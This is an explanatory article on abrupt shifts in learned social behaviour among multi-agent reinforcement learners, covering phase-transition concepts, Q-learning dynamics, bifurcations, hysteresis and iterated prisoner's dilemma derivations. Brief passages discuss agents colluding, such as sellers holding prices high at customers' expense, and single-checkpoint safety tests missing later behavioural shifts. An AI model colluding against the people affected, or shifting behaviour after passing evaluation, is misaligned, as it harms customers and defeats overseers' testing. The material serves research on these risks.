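# Sudden Changes in Social Behaviour During Multi-Agent Training

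## What counts as a phase transition in learned social behaviour?

Multi-agent training means training two or more AI systems at once, in a setting where each one's results depend on what the others do. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues trained a group of agents to harvest a shared resource that regrows as long as some of it remains. The stock stayed healthy for hundreds of rounds of training. Then, although the rules hadn't changed, the agents quite suddenly began to exhaust it in every round.

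Researchers often call a sudden change in social behaviour a phase transition, a term from physics for events such as the freezing of water. In writing about learning agents, the term covers at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Distinguishing them requires a few basic ideas from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### How agents learn

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and then receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. In the simplest studies, the policy is a table with a handful of entries, while in larger ones it is a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the agent's long-run reward. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the long-run value of each action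 in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

Two settings, discounting and exploration, have a large effect on how agents learn to treat each other. Discounting multiplies the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.6$, a reward two steps away counts for 36 per cent of its face value. Exploration means deliberately choosing actions that currently look worse. Without it, an agent could keep a mediocre habit for ever because it never tried the alternative. In a common scheme, the agent takes its top-rated action most of the time and tries something else with a small probability $\epsilon$.

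With several agents, the designer also has to decide how they learn together. In independent learning, each agent applies its own learning rule to its own observations and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. In self-play, an agent trains with or against current or earlier copies of itself. Either way, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's parameters at one moment of training and stay fixed even if the run continues.

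### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, which is the selfish action. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran their experiments with these payoffs to the agent whose choice is on the left:

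| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| **Defect** | 3.8 | 2 |

Defecting earns 3.8 rather than 3.6 if the other agent cooperates, and 2 rather than 1.8 if the other defects. Defection always earns 0.2 more, so two agents that each maximize their own payoff get 2 apiece, although they would each get 3.6 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own.

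Repetition changes this, provided the game has no known last round. An agent following the strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both agents made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Suppose two agents follow it and one defects out of turn. The defector gets 3.8 instead of 3.6. Because their moves differed, both agents defect in the next round and get 2 instead of 3.6. Their moves then match, so they return to cooperation. The defector gains 0.2 immediately and loses 1.6 a round later, so defecting is worthwhile only if $0.2 > 1.6\gamma$, that is, if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.125. Bertrand and colleagues used 0.6, which makes the discounted loss almost five times the gain.

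Pavlov against Pavlov is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. So is permanent defection, since cooperating with a partner who defects whatever happens just costs 0.2 a round. One game with one set of payoffs has an equilibrium worth 2 a round and another worth 3.6, and the payoffs alone do not determine which of them a pair of learners will reach. As Bertrand and colleagues stress, that depends on the path learning takes. (Whether cooperation is good news is a separate matter. Two sellers who both hold their prices high are cooperating in this sense, and their customers pay for it.)

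### A moving target

When an agent learns alone, its environment follows fixed rules, and more experience brings its estimates closer to the true values. If other agents are also learning, those values change as the others' behaviour changes. In the game above, cooperating earns on average $1.8 + 1.8p$ in a single round, where $p$ is the probability that the partner cooperates. This is 3.42 if the partner cooperates nine times in ten. If the partner learns to defect nine times in ten, cooperating earns only 1.98, and the agent's earlier estimate is badly wrong even though the game is the same. The agent then adjusts its own behaviour, which changes what the partner faces, and the partner adjusts in turn.

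In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) uses the term "kernel drift" to describe how, from each agent's point of view, the probabilities linking its actions to what happens next shift whenever another agent updates its policy. The resulting feedback between agents can die down, cycle or build up, so a group of learners can move far from behaviour that had seemed stable.

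### Three things that share the name

One use of "phase transition" concerns where training ends up. In this sense, a transition occurs when a small change in a control parameter alters which behaviours are stable. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) defines a control parameter as a quantity whose variation can drive a system from one regime to another. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Collective cooperative intelligence*. They modelled two learners in a social dilemma where defection also makes the environment more likely to collapse, and followed the learning from 250 random starting points at each of many discount factors. Below 0.7, every starting point led to full defection, and above 0.85, every one led to full cooperation. In between, both outcomes were stable and the starting point determined which one the learners reached. Barfuss and colleagues compare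 this with water, which is ice, liquid or steam depending on temperature and pressure.

Each point on a graph of this kind is a separate, finished training run, so the graph doesn't show how fast behaviour changed during any run. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a population of learners who keep track of reputations. As the temptation to defect rises past a critical range, the population switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection, with a zone where either can persist. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that cooperation declined as exploration increased or as the payoffs grew harsher, and describes the transition as "continuous, not abrupt". That finding leaves some doubt because it rests on averages over 30 runs per setting, and averages can hide abrupt changes. In the model of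 Barfuss and colleagues, for example, the stable end points between 0.7 and 0.85 are full cooperation and full defection, but the average level of cooperation climbs smoothly because a growing share of starting points leads to cooperation.

How the researcher draws the boundary matters too. Yamaguchi trained agents to reach a common goal on grids of four sizes and at several densities of agents, and mapped the results into coordinated, fragile and disordered regimes. Success fell steeply towards zero as the grid became crowded. But the map is based on each condition's distance from a reference point, the 60th percentile of success and of stability across the 19 conditions tested, so a different choice of conditions would have put the boundaries somewhere else.

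The harvesting agents illustrate another use of the term: a rapid change as training proceeds, with every setting fixed. Barfuss and colleagues show that behaviour can seem settled before such a change. They compared two learning paths that began almost alike. Both appeared to have converged after about 180 steps and stayed there for more than 200 more, then moved to drastically different strategies. In practice, this kind of change can be hard to distinguish from a change in the stable outcomes, because many training schedules adjust a control parameter during the run. Exploration, for example, commonly starts high and shrinks. If behaviour changes suddenly halfway through such a run, the cause may be the accumulated learning, the lower exploration, or both.

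Finally, the jump may come from how behaviour is scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, states this as a proposition. Suppose an underlying quantity $s$ improves smoothly, and the reported result is 1 when $s$ is at least a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The result then jumps from 0 to 1 when $s$ reaches $\tau$, even though $s$ is still changing smoothly. For example, if a researcher labels a pair of agents "cooperative" once 90 per cent of their moves are cooperative, the label changes as the rate rises from 89 to 91 per cent. Researchers disagree about how many of the jumps reported in AI are of this kind.

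A threshold can also be part of the mechanism by which learning agents choose actions. A Q-learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, so when the value of cooperating gradually overtakes the value of defecting, the agent switches its move and its partner has to respond to the new one. The same run would therefore look gradual in a plot of the estimates and sudden in a plot of the moves.

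### What physics requires of the term

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes a phase transition as a change from one behaviour to another that shows up in an order parameter, a statistical quantity such as the magnetisation of a magnet. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, while in a continuous one it changes without a jump, but still not smoothly. No finite system can have either kind, because the equations for a finite magnet add up a finite number of smooth terms, and such a sum is smooth. In practice the curve gets steeper as the number of particles grows, and only an infinite system has a true jump. Evidence for a phase transition in the physicists' sense therefore has to show how the curve changes with system size, and a single steep curve is not enough.

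Training runs seldom come with anything of the kind. Zhao makes this point about grokking, the best-known sudden change in a single network. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Grokking experiments usually have no built-in large-system limit, and Zhao recommends an order parameter that is tied to the internal mechanism and distinct from the accuracy it is supposed to explain. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of declaring a transition after fitting an S-shaped curve to one training run.

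They also ran the tests needed to support the claim. Their networks learned addition modulo a prime number, and they treated the prime as the size of the system. The order parameter was the degree to which a network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions, and the control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums that the network saw in training. Over 13 primes, with 50 runs per condition, the change became sharper as the prime grew, and the curves for different primes crossed near the same fraction, about 0.4. Fluctuations between runs kept growing with size, whereas they would have levelled off if the change were merely smooth. A follow-up with larger primes strengthened the evidence for a phase transition but did not establish whether it is a jump or continuous.

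This evidence is careful but narrow. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and measured networks in their final state. They showed a change in where training ends up, but this doesn't settle whether the sudden improvement during a run should also be called a phase transition. Each network also learned alone, rather than alongside other agents.

The obvious measure of size for social behaviour is the number of agents, but many of the models have only two. The transitions that Barfuss and colleagues describe are exact even with two agents because they replaced the noisy learning process with averaged equations, as if each agent learned from an unlimited batch of experience. In such equations, a stable outcome appears or disappears at a precise point, called a bifurcation. Real training uses limited and noisy experience, which blurs the transition. When a study of learning agents reports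 a phase transition without taking the limit of infinitely many agents or unlimited experience, the claim means only that some quantity changed quickly. How much that claim matters depends on what the researchers measured, what they varied and how fast the quantity changed compared with the rest of the run.

### Phase transitions as a safety concern

The idea appears in the literature on AI risk largely because of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that make failure more likely. One factor, "destabilising dynamics", includes feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions and distributional shift, which is a mismatch between the conditions an agent trained in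 and those it later meets. The report describes a phase transition as an abrupt qualitative shift in the behaviour of the whole system, caused by a small external change such as the arrival of new agents. Formally, it identifies a phase transition with a bifurcation.

Hammond and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is a theoretical result. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analysed a smoothed form of Q-learning and proved that an infinitesimal change in the exploration setting can alter the number and stability of equilibria. It also proved that, for any factor, however large, a period of exploration leaves every agent worse off by that factor in some games and better off by that factor in others. Hammond and colleagues mention only the losses. Their second kind of evidence is grokking and similar changes in single networks, which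 fits their own definition poorly because grokking needs no external change and involves no second agent.

So the case for concern rests on a theorem about simple games and an analogy with networks trained alone. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that research on destabilising dynamics in general has mostly studied small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. This evidence doesn't rule out abrupt shifts among more capable agents or show how common they would be.

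Their suggested remedies include rules that would pause the interaction between systems, or restore earlier strategies, once behaviour leaves set bounds. Such rules act after the change has begun, so it would be better to know whether developers can predict a shift early enough to stop the run or alter its settings.

A safety test of a single checkpoint can miss later changes in behaviour. If someone had tested the two learners of Barfuss and colleagues at step 300, both paths would have looked settled, and the test would have given little hint of where either was going. Freezing the agent's parameters after the test solves only part of this problem. Hammond and colleagues point out that the adaptation of other agents is a major source of distributional shift, so a frozen agent can still face partners and opponents unlike any in the test.

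## Why can small learning steps produce a sudden change in strategy?

Learning rules usually change an agent a little at a time. A Q-learner, for example, moves its estimate of an action's value only part of the way, often a tenth or a hundredth, towards a target based on the latest reward. Behaviour can still change abruptly. In the simplest case, this happens when the estimate for one action overtakes the estimate for another.

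### When two estimates cross

In a Stag Hunt, two agents do best if both cooperate, but an agent that cooperates alone does worst. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria.

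Suppose that each agent takes its top-rated action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random. It then takes the top-rated action 95 per cent of the time in all. What an agent can expect to earn depends on which action its partner rates higher:

| Partner's top-rated action | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.2 | 1.05 |
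| Cooperate | 3.8 | 1.95 |

When the partner's estimate for cooperating rises from just below its estimate for defecting to just above it, the partner goes from cooperating 5 per cent of the time to 95 per cent, even though its estimates have hardly changed. The first agent's average reward for cooperating then rises from 0.2 to 3.8. The first agent's estimates start to move in a new direction, and once its estimate for cooperating also exceeds its estimate for defecting, both agents cooperate.

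Geng and colleagues describe this kind of learning as movement through regions, one for each combination of top-rated actions. Within a region, the estimates drift smoothly towards the values that those actions produce. If the same actions would still be rated highest at those values, the region contains a stable resting point. Otherwise, the estimates drift out of the region, and the direction of drift changes abruptly at the boundary.

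A single learner can also change strategy suddenly. *Does DQN Learn?* (2022) mapped the average direction of Q-learning updates for one agent and found that it jumps at every boundary between two policies. In some cases the estimates stayed at a boundary and the agent switched back and forth between the policies on either side. When several agents learn together, each agent's switch also changes the experience the others learn from, which can cause them to switch too.

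### Smooth Q-learning

Abrupt change doesn't depend on this all-or-nothing way of choosing. Many Q-learners use Boltzmann exploration instead, which gives every action some probability and gives higher-rated actions more. Sato and Crutchfield (2003), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, were among the first to derive a smooth equation for such learners. Leonardos and Piliouras write it as

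$$\frac{\dot{x}_i}{x_i} = \beta\,(u_i - \bar{u}) \;-\; \alpha\Big(\ln x_i - \sum_j x_j \ln x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the probability that an agent takes action $i$, and $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that probability changes. $u_i$ is the average reward for action $i$ given the other agents' current behaviour, and $\bar{u}$ is the agent's average reward over all its actions. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent's choices respond to rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it forgets past rewards.

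The $\beta$ term makes an action more likely if it earns more than the agent's average. On its own it is the replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of successful types in a population. The $\alpha$ term pushes the other way, towards choosing all actions equally often, and so keeps the agent exploring. The ratio $T = \alpha/\beta$ is the exploration level, often called the temperature. (Because $x_i$ multiplies the whole right-hand side, a rare action that pays well can gain ground slowly at first and then take over.)

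At a resting point the two terms cancel for every action. Solving for the probabilities gives

$$x_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

When this holds for every agent at once, the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, a softened Nash equilibrium in which better actions are more likely but never certain. As $T$ approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, and when $T$ is very large, the agents choose almost at random. Since each agent's rewards depend on the others' probabilities, the equations can have several solutions for the same $T$.

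### One resting point becomes three

Take two agents that each earn 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and 0 otherwise, like drivers settling on a side of the road. If the partner chooses A with probability $x$, then A earns $x$ on average and B earns $1-x$, a difference of $2x-1$. With equal exploration, both agents have the same $x$ at any resting point, so

$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x-1)/T}}$$

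One solution is always $x = 1/2$, because neither action is better against a partner who chooses each with equal probability. Whether there are others depends on how strongly the agents react to each other. Suppose the partner's probability of choosing A rises from $1/2$ by a small amount $d$. A's advantage becomes $2d$, and the agent's own best-fitting probability rises by about $d/(2T)$. If $T$ is above $1/2$, this rise is smaller than $d$ and the disturbance dies out. If $T$ is below $1/2$, the rise is larger than $d$, so each agent's lean towards A strengthens the other's.

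The even split is then unstable, and a stable solution appears on each side of it. At $T = 0.25$, the stable solutions are near 0.98 and 0.02. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation.

The split begins gradually, as the upper solution shows:

| Exploration level $T$ | Upper solution for $x$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 |
| 0.499 | 0.54 |
| 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 |

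The curve is very steep just below $1/2$, but it has no gap. If a developer lowers exploration slowly enough, the agents pass through every value between 0.50 and 0.98. A bifurcation can therefore change which behaviours are stable without causing a jump. Which way the agents go depends on any slight preference they have when $T$ falls below $1/2$.

*Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) looked for a pitchfork bifurcation among independent Q-learners. Three or six players competed by choosing positions along a line, and the control parameter was the reach of each player's influence. The Q-learners' final positions split into clusters in much the same pattern as under smooth learning equations, but they were more scattered.

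### Hysteresis

Agents change strategy suddenly only if the resting point they occupy disappears. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give an example with two players, X and Y, who want to choose the same action but prefer different ones. If both choose A, X earns 10 and Y earns 2. If both choose B, X earns 5 and Y earns 4. If they choose different actions, neither earns anything.

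Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that X and Y choose A. Y's exploration level stays at 2, while X's level, $T_x$, starts at about 1. The players begin at $x = 0.05$ and $y = 0.14$, so both usually choose B. Yang and colleagues raise $T_x$ until only one resting point is left, then lower it to 1 again. X now almost always chooses A, with $x$ at about 0.997, even though both exploration levels are the same as at the start.

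The paper's equation for the resting points also gives the values in between:

| X's exploration level $T_x$ | $x$ while exploration rises | $x$ while it falls again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.997 |
| 1.25 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

At $T_x = 1$, there are stable resting points at $x = 0.05$ and $x = 0.997$, and an unstable one at about $x = 0.39$. As $T_x$ rises, the lower stable point moves up and the unstable one moves down. When $T_x$ is about 1.51, they meet near $x = 0.26$ and both vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. No resting point remains nearby, so learning carries $x$ to about 0.98. The move takes some learning time, but a tiny increase in $T_x$ is enough to start it.

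Lowering $T_x$ doesn't return the players to their earlier strategies, because the upper resting point stays stable throughout the decrease. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Because of it, a developer who sees bad behaviour appear after a change of settings may not be able to remove it by restoring the old ones.

The effect can also be useful. If both players always chose A, they would earn 12 between them instead of 9, though Y would be worse off. Yang and colleagues propose using a temporary rise in exploration to move a system permanently to a better equilibrium. Which equilibrium it reaches also depends on Y's exploration level. Their formula puts the threshold for that level in this game at $(4-2)/(2\ln 2)$, or about 1.44. If Y's level is fixed below that, the same rise and fall in $T_x$ leaves the players near B. The move to A is permanent only in the sense that restoring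 $T_x$ won't undo it. Undoing it takes a second round of exploration with a different setting for Y.

### Catastrophes despite guarantees

Leonardos and Piliouras show that shifts of this kind are compatible with strong guarantees about smooth Q-learning. One guarantee limits regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same play by the others. If payoffs include a bonus for randomness, which represents the value of exploring, an agent's total regret stays below a constant in every game, however long it plays. For an agent that starts by choosing evenly among $n$ actions, the constant is $\ln n$, or about 2.3 for ten actions.

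Leonardos and Piliouras also prove convergence in weighted potential games. In these games, whenever one agent changes its action, its payoff changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in a single shared function, the potential. They add a term for the agents' randomness to the potential and prove that learning always moves uphill on this modified function until it reaches a set of quantal response equilibria. Changing the exploration level reshapes the landscape. It can have many peaks with no exploration, but with a lot of exploration only one remains, close to random choice.

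Neither guarantee rules out a sudden loss. In the Stag Hunt that Leonardos and Piliouras use, two agents earn 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1.5 each if both play safe. If only one hunts, it earns 0 and the other earns 2. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting earns 1.5 on average and playing safe earns 1.75. Playing safe is therefore the risk-dominant choice, although the agents earn twice as much when both hunt as when both play safe.

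In games like this, with two actions and aligned interests, the resting points provably form two separate pieces when plotted against the agents' exploration levels. If the agents start on the piece where both hunt, enough exploration by even one of them eliminates the resting points on that piece. The agents then move to the other piece and stay there when exploration returns to zero. If both agents explore equally, the equation for the resting points gives a break at an exploration level of $T \approx 0.36$, where the probability of hunting falls from about 0.82 to about 0.02.

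The agents end up with 1.5 each instead of 3, even though the guarantees on regret and convergence both hold. An agent that plays safe has low regret because its partner also plays safe, so hunting alone would earn nothing. The convergence theorem guarantees that the agents reach a resting point, but it may be a poor one. In this game the potential is highest at the safe outcome, so increasing the potential can lead to lower payoffs.

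When the agents' interests conflict, the pieces can join, and the result depends on when and how much each agent explores. In a simulation of the Battle of the Sexes, where the agents want to match but prefer different actions, changing only one agent's exploration schedule changed the outcome. Leonardos and Piliouras also tried a larger game with ten actions per agent and random payoffs, starting from 100 different points. The runs first settled on different outcomes. High exploration then brought them all to nearly random play, and as exploration fell, they all reached the same outcome, which happened to be the one with the highest potential.

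### Where real training departs from the equation

The smooth equation describes average behaviour. Its derivation assumes that an agent plays many rounds with a fixed policy before updating it, and that the other agents' behaviour stays constant during those rounds. It also assumes that the game has no memory and no changing environment. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) relaxes that last assumption for actor–critic learners, which store a policy separately from their value estimates. The paper's analysis still relies on separating fast changes from slow ones.

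Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, tested how much experience agents need between updates for averaged equations to match their learning. Two agents faced a social dilemma in an environment that could collapse. Barfuss compared the equations with ten runs of a learning algorithm at each of three batch sizes (the number of rounds between updates). The match was almost perfect with 5,000 rounds and good with 500. With 50, the agents' behaviour in the healthy environment looked random, although the equations predicted that they would learn to protect it.

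After every round, ordinary Q-learning updates only its estimate for the action the agent has just taken. The smooth equation treats all the estimates as if they updated together. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show that this difference can change the outcome completely. They list the paper by Leonardos and Piliouras among those that don't mention the problem. The simulations in that paper also use averaged updates, so they illustrate its theorems without testing them against ordinary Q-learning.

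Goll and colleagues ran two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with a learning rate of 0.01, an exploration level of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The smooth equation predicts that both agents settle within a few hundred steps and then cooperate about 23 per cent of the time. In one run, however, they settled into a lopsided pattern in which one agent almost always defected. After about 70,000 steps they abruptly began to oscillate and never stopped. In another run they seemed to have learned mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps before they fell into the same lopsided pattern and later the same oscillation.

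No setting changed in either run. The delay arises because an agent that almost never cooperates almost never updates its estimate for cooperating. An estimate that is far too low can therefore take tens of thousands of steps to correct, and until then the agent's behaviour looks settled. Once the estimate is close enough, the agent cooperates more. This raises its partner's rewards, mostly for defecting, so the partner's cooperation then collapses. These are single runs and the timing varies, but the averaged model that Goll and colleagues built to include unequal updating reproduces both the long plateaus and the oscillations.

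### Basins of attraction and noise

When several resting points are stable, each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which average learning leads to it. In the driving game at $T = 0.25$, two agents end near $x = 0.98$ if both start slightly above $1/2$, and near $x = 0.02$ if both start slightly below. Near the boundary between basins, a tiny difference early in training decides which resting point the agents reach.

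In the averaged learning equations, agents that have settled inside a basin stay there. But these equations leave out sampling error, as Barfuss explains in the lecture chapter *Learning dynamics*. In real training, a run of unusual samples can push the agents over the boundary into another basin.

Geng and colleagues tested this in their Stag Hunt. They started Q-learners in mutual defection, trained them by self-play and kept exploration at 0.1. The learners often switched to cooperation, and switched sooner when each update used a smaller batch of experience. The curves are averages over 100 runs, so they don't show how fast any one run switched.

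A formula in the same paper shows what controls the rate of switching. When exploration is rare but each batch still contains many exploratory moves, the rate is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{B}{\alpha}\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. The gap $g$ is how much more the current action earns than the alternative, and the spread $s$ is the difference between the alternative's best and worst rewards. A wide spread makes switching easier because a few lucky samples can then make the alternative look better than it is. Large batches and small learning rates average the luck away.

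In mutual defection, switching to cooperation means giving up a reward of 1 for a reward of 0, so $g = 1$. Cooperating can earn from 0 to 4, depending on whether the partner also cooperates, so $s = 4$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the exponent is $-0.625B$, and ten extra samples per batch make the switch about 500 times rarer. For the return to defection, $g = 2$ and $s = 1$, so the exponent is $-40B$. Learners that have switched to cooperation are therefore very unlikely to switch back.

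Exploration and sampling noise both add randomness to training, but they can push learners towards different outcomes. In the Stag Hunt of Leonardos and Piliouras, a period of high exploration leads Boltzmann learners to the safe outcome, which has the lower payoff. Under the formula of Geng and colleagues, with the same payoffs, a switch from playing safe to hunting is much more likely than the reverse, so sampling noise would favour the better outcome among their learners.

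### Learning that does not settle

Yang and colleagues prove that smooth Q-learning always settles in games with two players and two actions, as long as both players keep exploring, but it may not settle in larger games. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two players who learn a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors by gradually adjusting how often they make each move. When one player's gain was always the other's loss, learning could be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grew until the learning paths no longer resembled each other. For other payoffs, Sato and colleagues found chaotic transients, irregular stretches that eventually end.

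Sato and Crutchfield found that when agents gradually forget old rewards, their strategies can cycle or show intermittency, in which calm stretches alternate with irregular bursts. Such a burst would look like a sudden change in strategy, even though the settings and the set of stable outcomes had stayed the same.

*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* reports chaos even among agents whose interests are strongly aligned, when they learn with steps of fixed size. These agents earn less than they would at equilibrium because they keep failing to coordinate, whereas the players in Sato and colleagues' zero-sum game still earn their equilibrium payoff on average over time. Chaos can also arise when the environment changes. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, found resting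 points, cycles and chaos with just two agents, two actions and two states of the environment.

Learning may also settle less often as groups grow. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, analysed games with random payoffs and many possible actions. The range of learning settings that led to a stable point shrank to nothing as the number of players went to infinity. Random payoffs are a poor model of most tasks that developers train agents for, so this result doesn't show that large groups usually fail to settle in practice.

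Cycles also occur in games that are less artificial than a random game. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, three players with a short competitive reach kept cycling under both Q-learning and the smooth equations. A rapid change of strategy may therefore be part of a cycle rather than a move to a new resting point.

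## How do self-interested learners switch from defection to cooperation?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the Stag Hunt, defection earns a higher reward even against a cooperative partner. Q-learners without memory therefore have no stable state in which they rate cooperation above defection. Geng and colleagues show that these learners can at most reach a state in which they rate the two equally and cooperate more often than not. This state results from too little exploration and disappears when the agents explore more.

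Agents that remember the previous round can do better than those that don't, because they can learn to answer defection with defection. Bertrand and colleagues proved that these agents can start out always defecting and still learn to cooperate, and the proof is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Two players with one table

The agents in the proof remember only the last round. Its four possible outcomes are written with the agent's own move first: CC, CD, DC and DD. For each outcome, a table holds the estimated long-run value of cooperating next and of defecting next. For example, $Q(DD,C)$ is the estimate for cooperating after both agents defected.

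This is strict self-play, with both players choosing moves from the same table. The algorithm updates the table from the first player's experience. If both players made the same move in the last round, they look up the same row, so without exploration their next moves also match.

Four policies matter here:

| Last round | Always defect | Lose-shift | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
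| DD | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| CC | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| CD | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| DC | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Fixed point? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A policy is a fixed point if the values it produces still favour the actions it prescribes. Grim trigger is a fixed point, but it is fragile because one exploratory defection ends cooperation and only another accident can restore it. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is not a fixed point. Geng and colleagues explain that an agent facing a tit-for-tat partner does best by always cooperating if it is patient and by always defecting if it isn't.

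### The two switches

In Bertrand and colleagues' version of the game, a player gets $2g$ for mutual cooperation, $g$ for cooperating alone, $2+g$ for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection, where $g$ is between 1 and 2. Their main example uses a discount factor of 0.6 and $g = 1.8$, which gives the payoffs of 3.6, 1.8, 3.8 and 2 used earlier.

Permanent mutual defection is worth $2/(1-0.6) = 5$, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth $3.6/(1-0.6) = 9$. If the players alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, their position just before they defect is worth $(2 + 0.6 \times 3.6)/(1-0.6^2) = 6.5$.

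The proof assumes that the players start with always defect, that the last round was DD, and that there is no exploration. It also puts three conditions on the starting estimates:

| General condition | In the example | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| $\frac{r_{DD}}{1-\gamma} < Q(DD,C)$ | $5 < Q(DD,C)$ | The switch to lose-shift |
| $Q(DD,C) < \frac{r_{DD}+\gamma r_{CC}}{1-\gamma^2} < Q(CC,C)$ and $Q(DD,D) < Q(CC,C)$ | $Q(DD,C) < 6.5 < Q(CC,C)$ and $Q(DD,D) < Q(CC,C)$ | The switch to Pavlov |
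| $Q(CC,C) < \frac{r_{CC}}{1-\gamma}$ | $Q(CC,C) < 9$ | Staying with Pavlov |

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the table starts with $Q(DD,D) = 6$, $Q(DD,C) = 5.5$, $Q(CC,D) = 8$ and $Q(CC,C) = 7$, which meets all the conditions. Applying the update rule round by round gives this history:

| | $Q(DD,D)$ | $Q(DD,C)$ | $Q(CC,D)$ | $Q(CC,C)$ | What both players do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
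| Start | 6.00 | 5.50 | 8.00 | 7.00 | Defect every round |
| After 17 rounds | just below 5.50 | 5.50 | 8.00 | 7.00 | Alternate |
| After 29 rounds | 5.50 | 6.70 | 6.97 | 7.00 | Cooperate every round |
| In the long run | 5.50 | 6.81 | 6.97 | 9.00 | Cooperate every round |

At first, both players defect after DD, so the only estimate that changes is $Q(DD,D)$. It starts too high and falls towards 5, the true value of permanent defection. After 17 rounds it drops below $Q(DD,C)$, which has stayed at 5.50 because neither player has cooperated after DD. Both players now cooperate after DD, which is the lose-shift policy.

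Mutual cooperation takes the players to CC, where they still rate defection higher, so they return to DD. As they alternate, $Q(DD,C)$ rises because cooperating has just earned 3.6, while $Q(CC,D)$ falls towards 6.5. Twelve rounds later, $Q(CC,D)$ drops below the untested $Q(CC,C)$. The players then cooperate after CC as well, which completes the Pavlov policy. From then on, only $Q(CC,C)$ changes, climbing towards 9 and further above $Q(CC,D)$.

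Over the first 17 rounds, the gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting closes steadily, but the moves and rewards stay the same because behaviour depends only on which estimate is higher. Bertrand and colleagues show that the time between switches grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In this example, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the first plateau from 17 rounds to 173, but the switch still happens in a single round. Slower learning therefore makes the switch look more abrupt compared with the rest of the run.

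The conditions also show how learning can stall. If $Q(DD,C)$ starts below 5, $Q(DD,D)$ never falls far enough to meet it, and the players defect for ever. If $Q(CC,C)$ starts below 6.5, the players can get stuck alternating. They would stay there only because they don't explore. Against a lose-shift partner, defecting after DD is worth 7.7 and cooperating only 7.5, so lose-shift isn't a fixed point.

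### What the theorem leaves out

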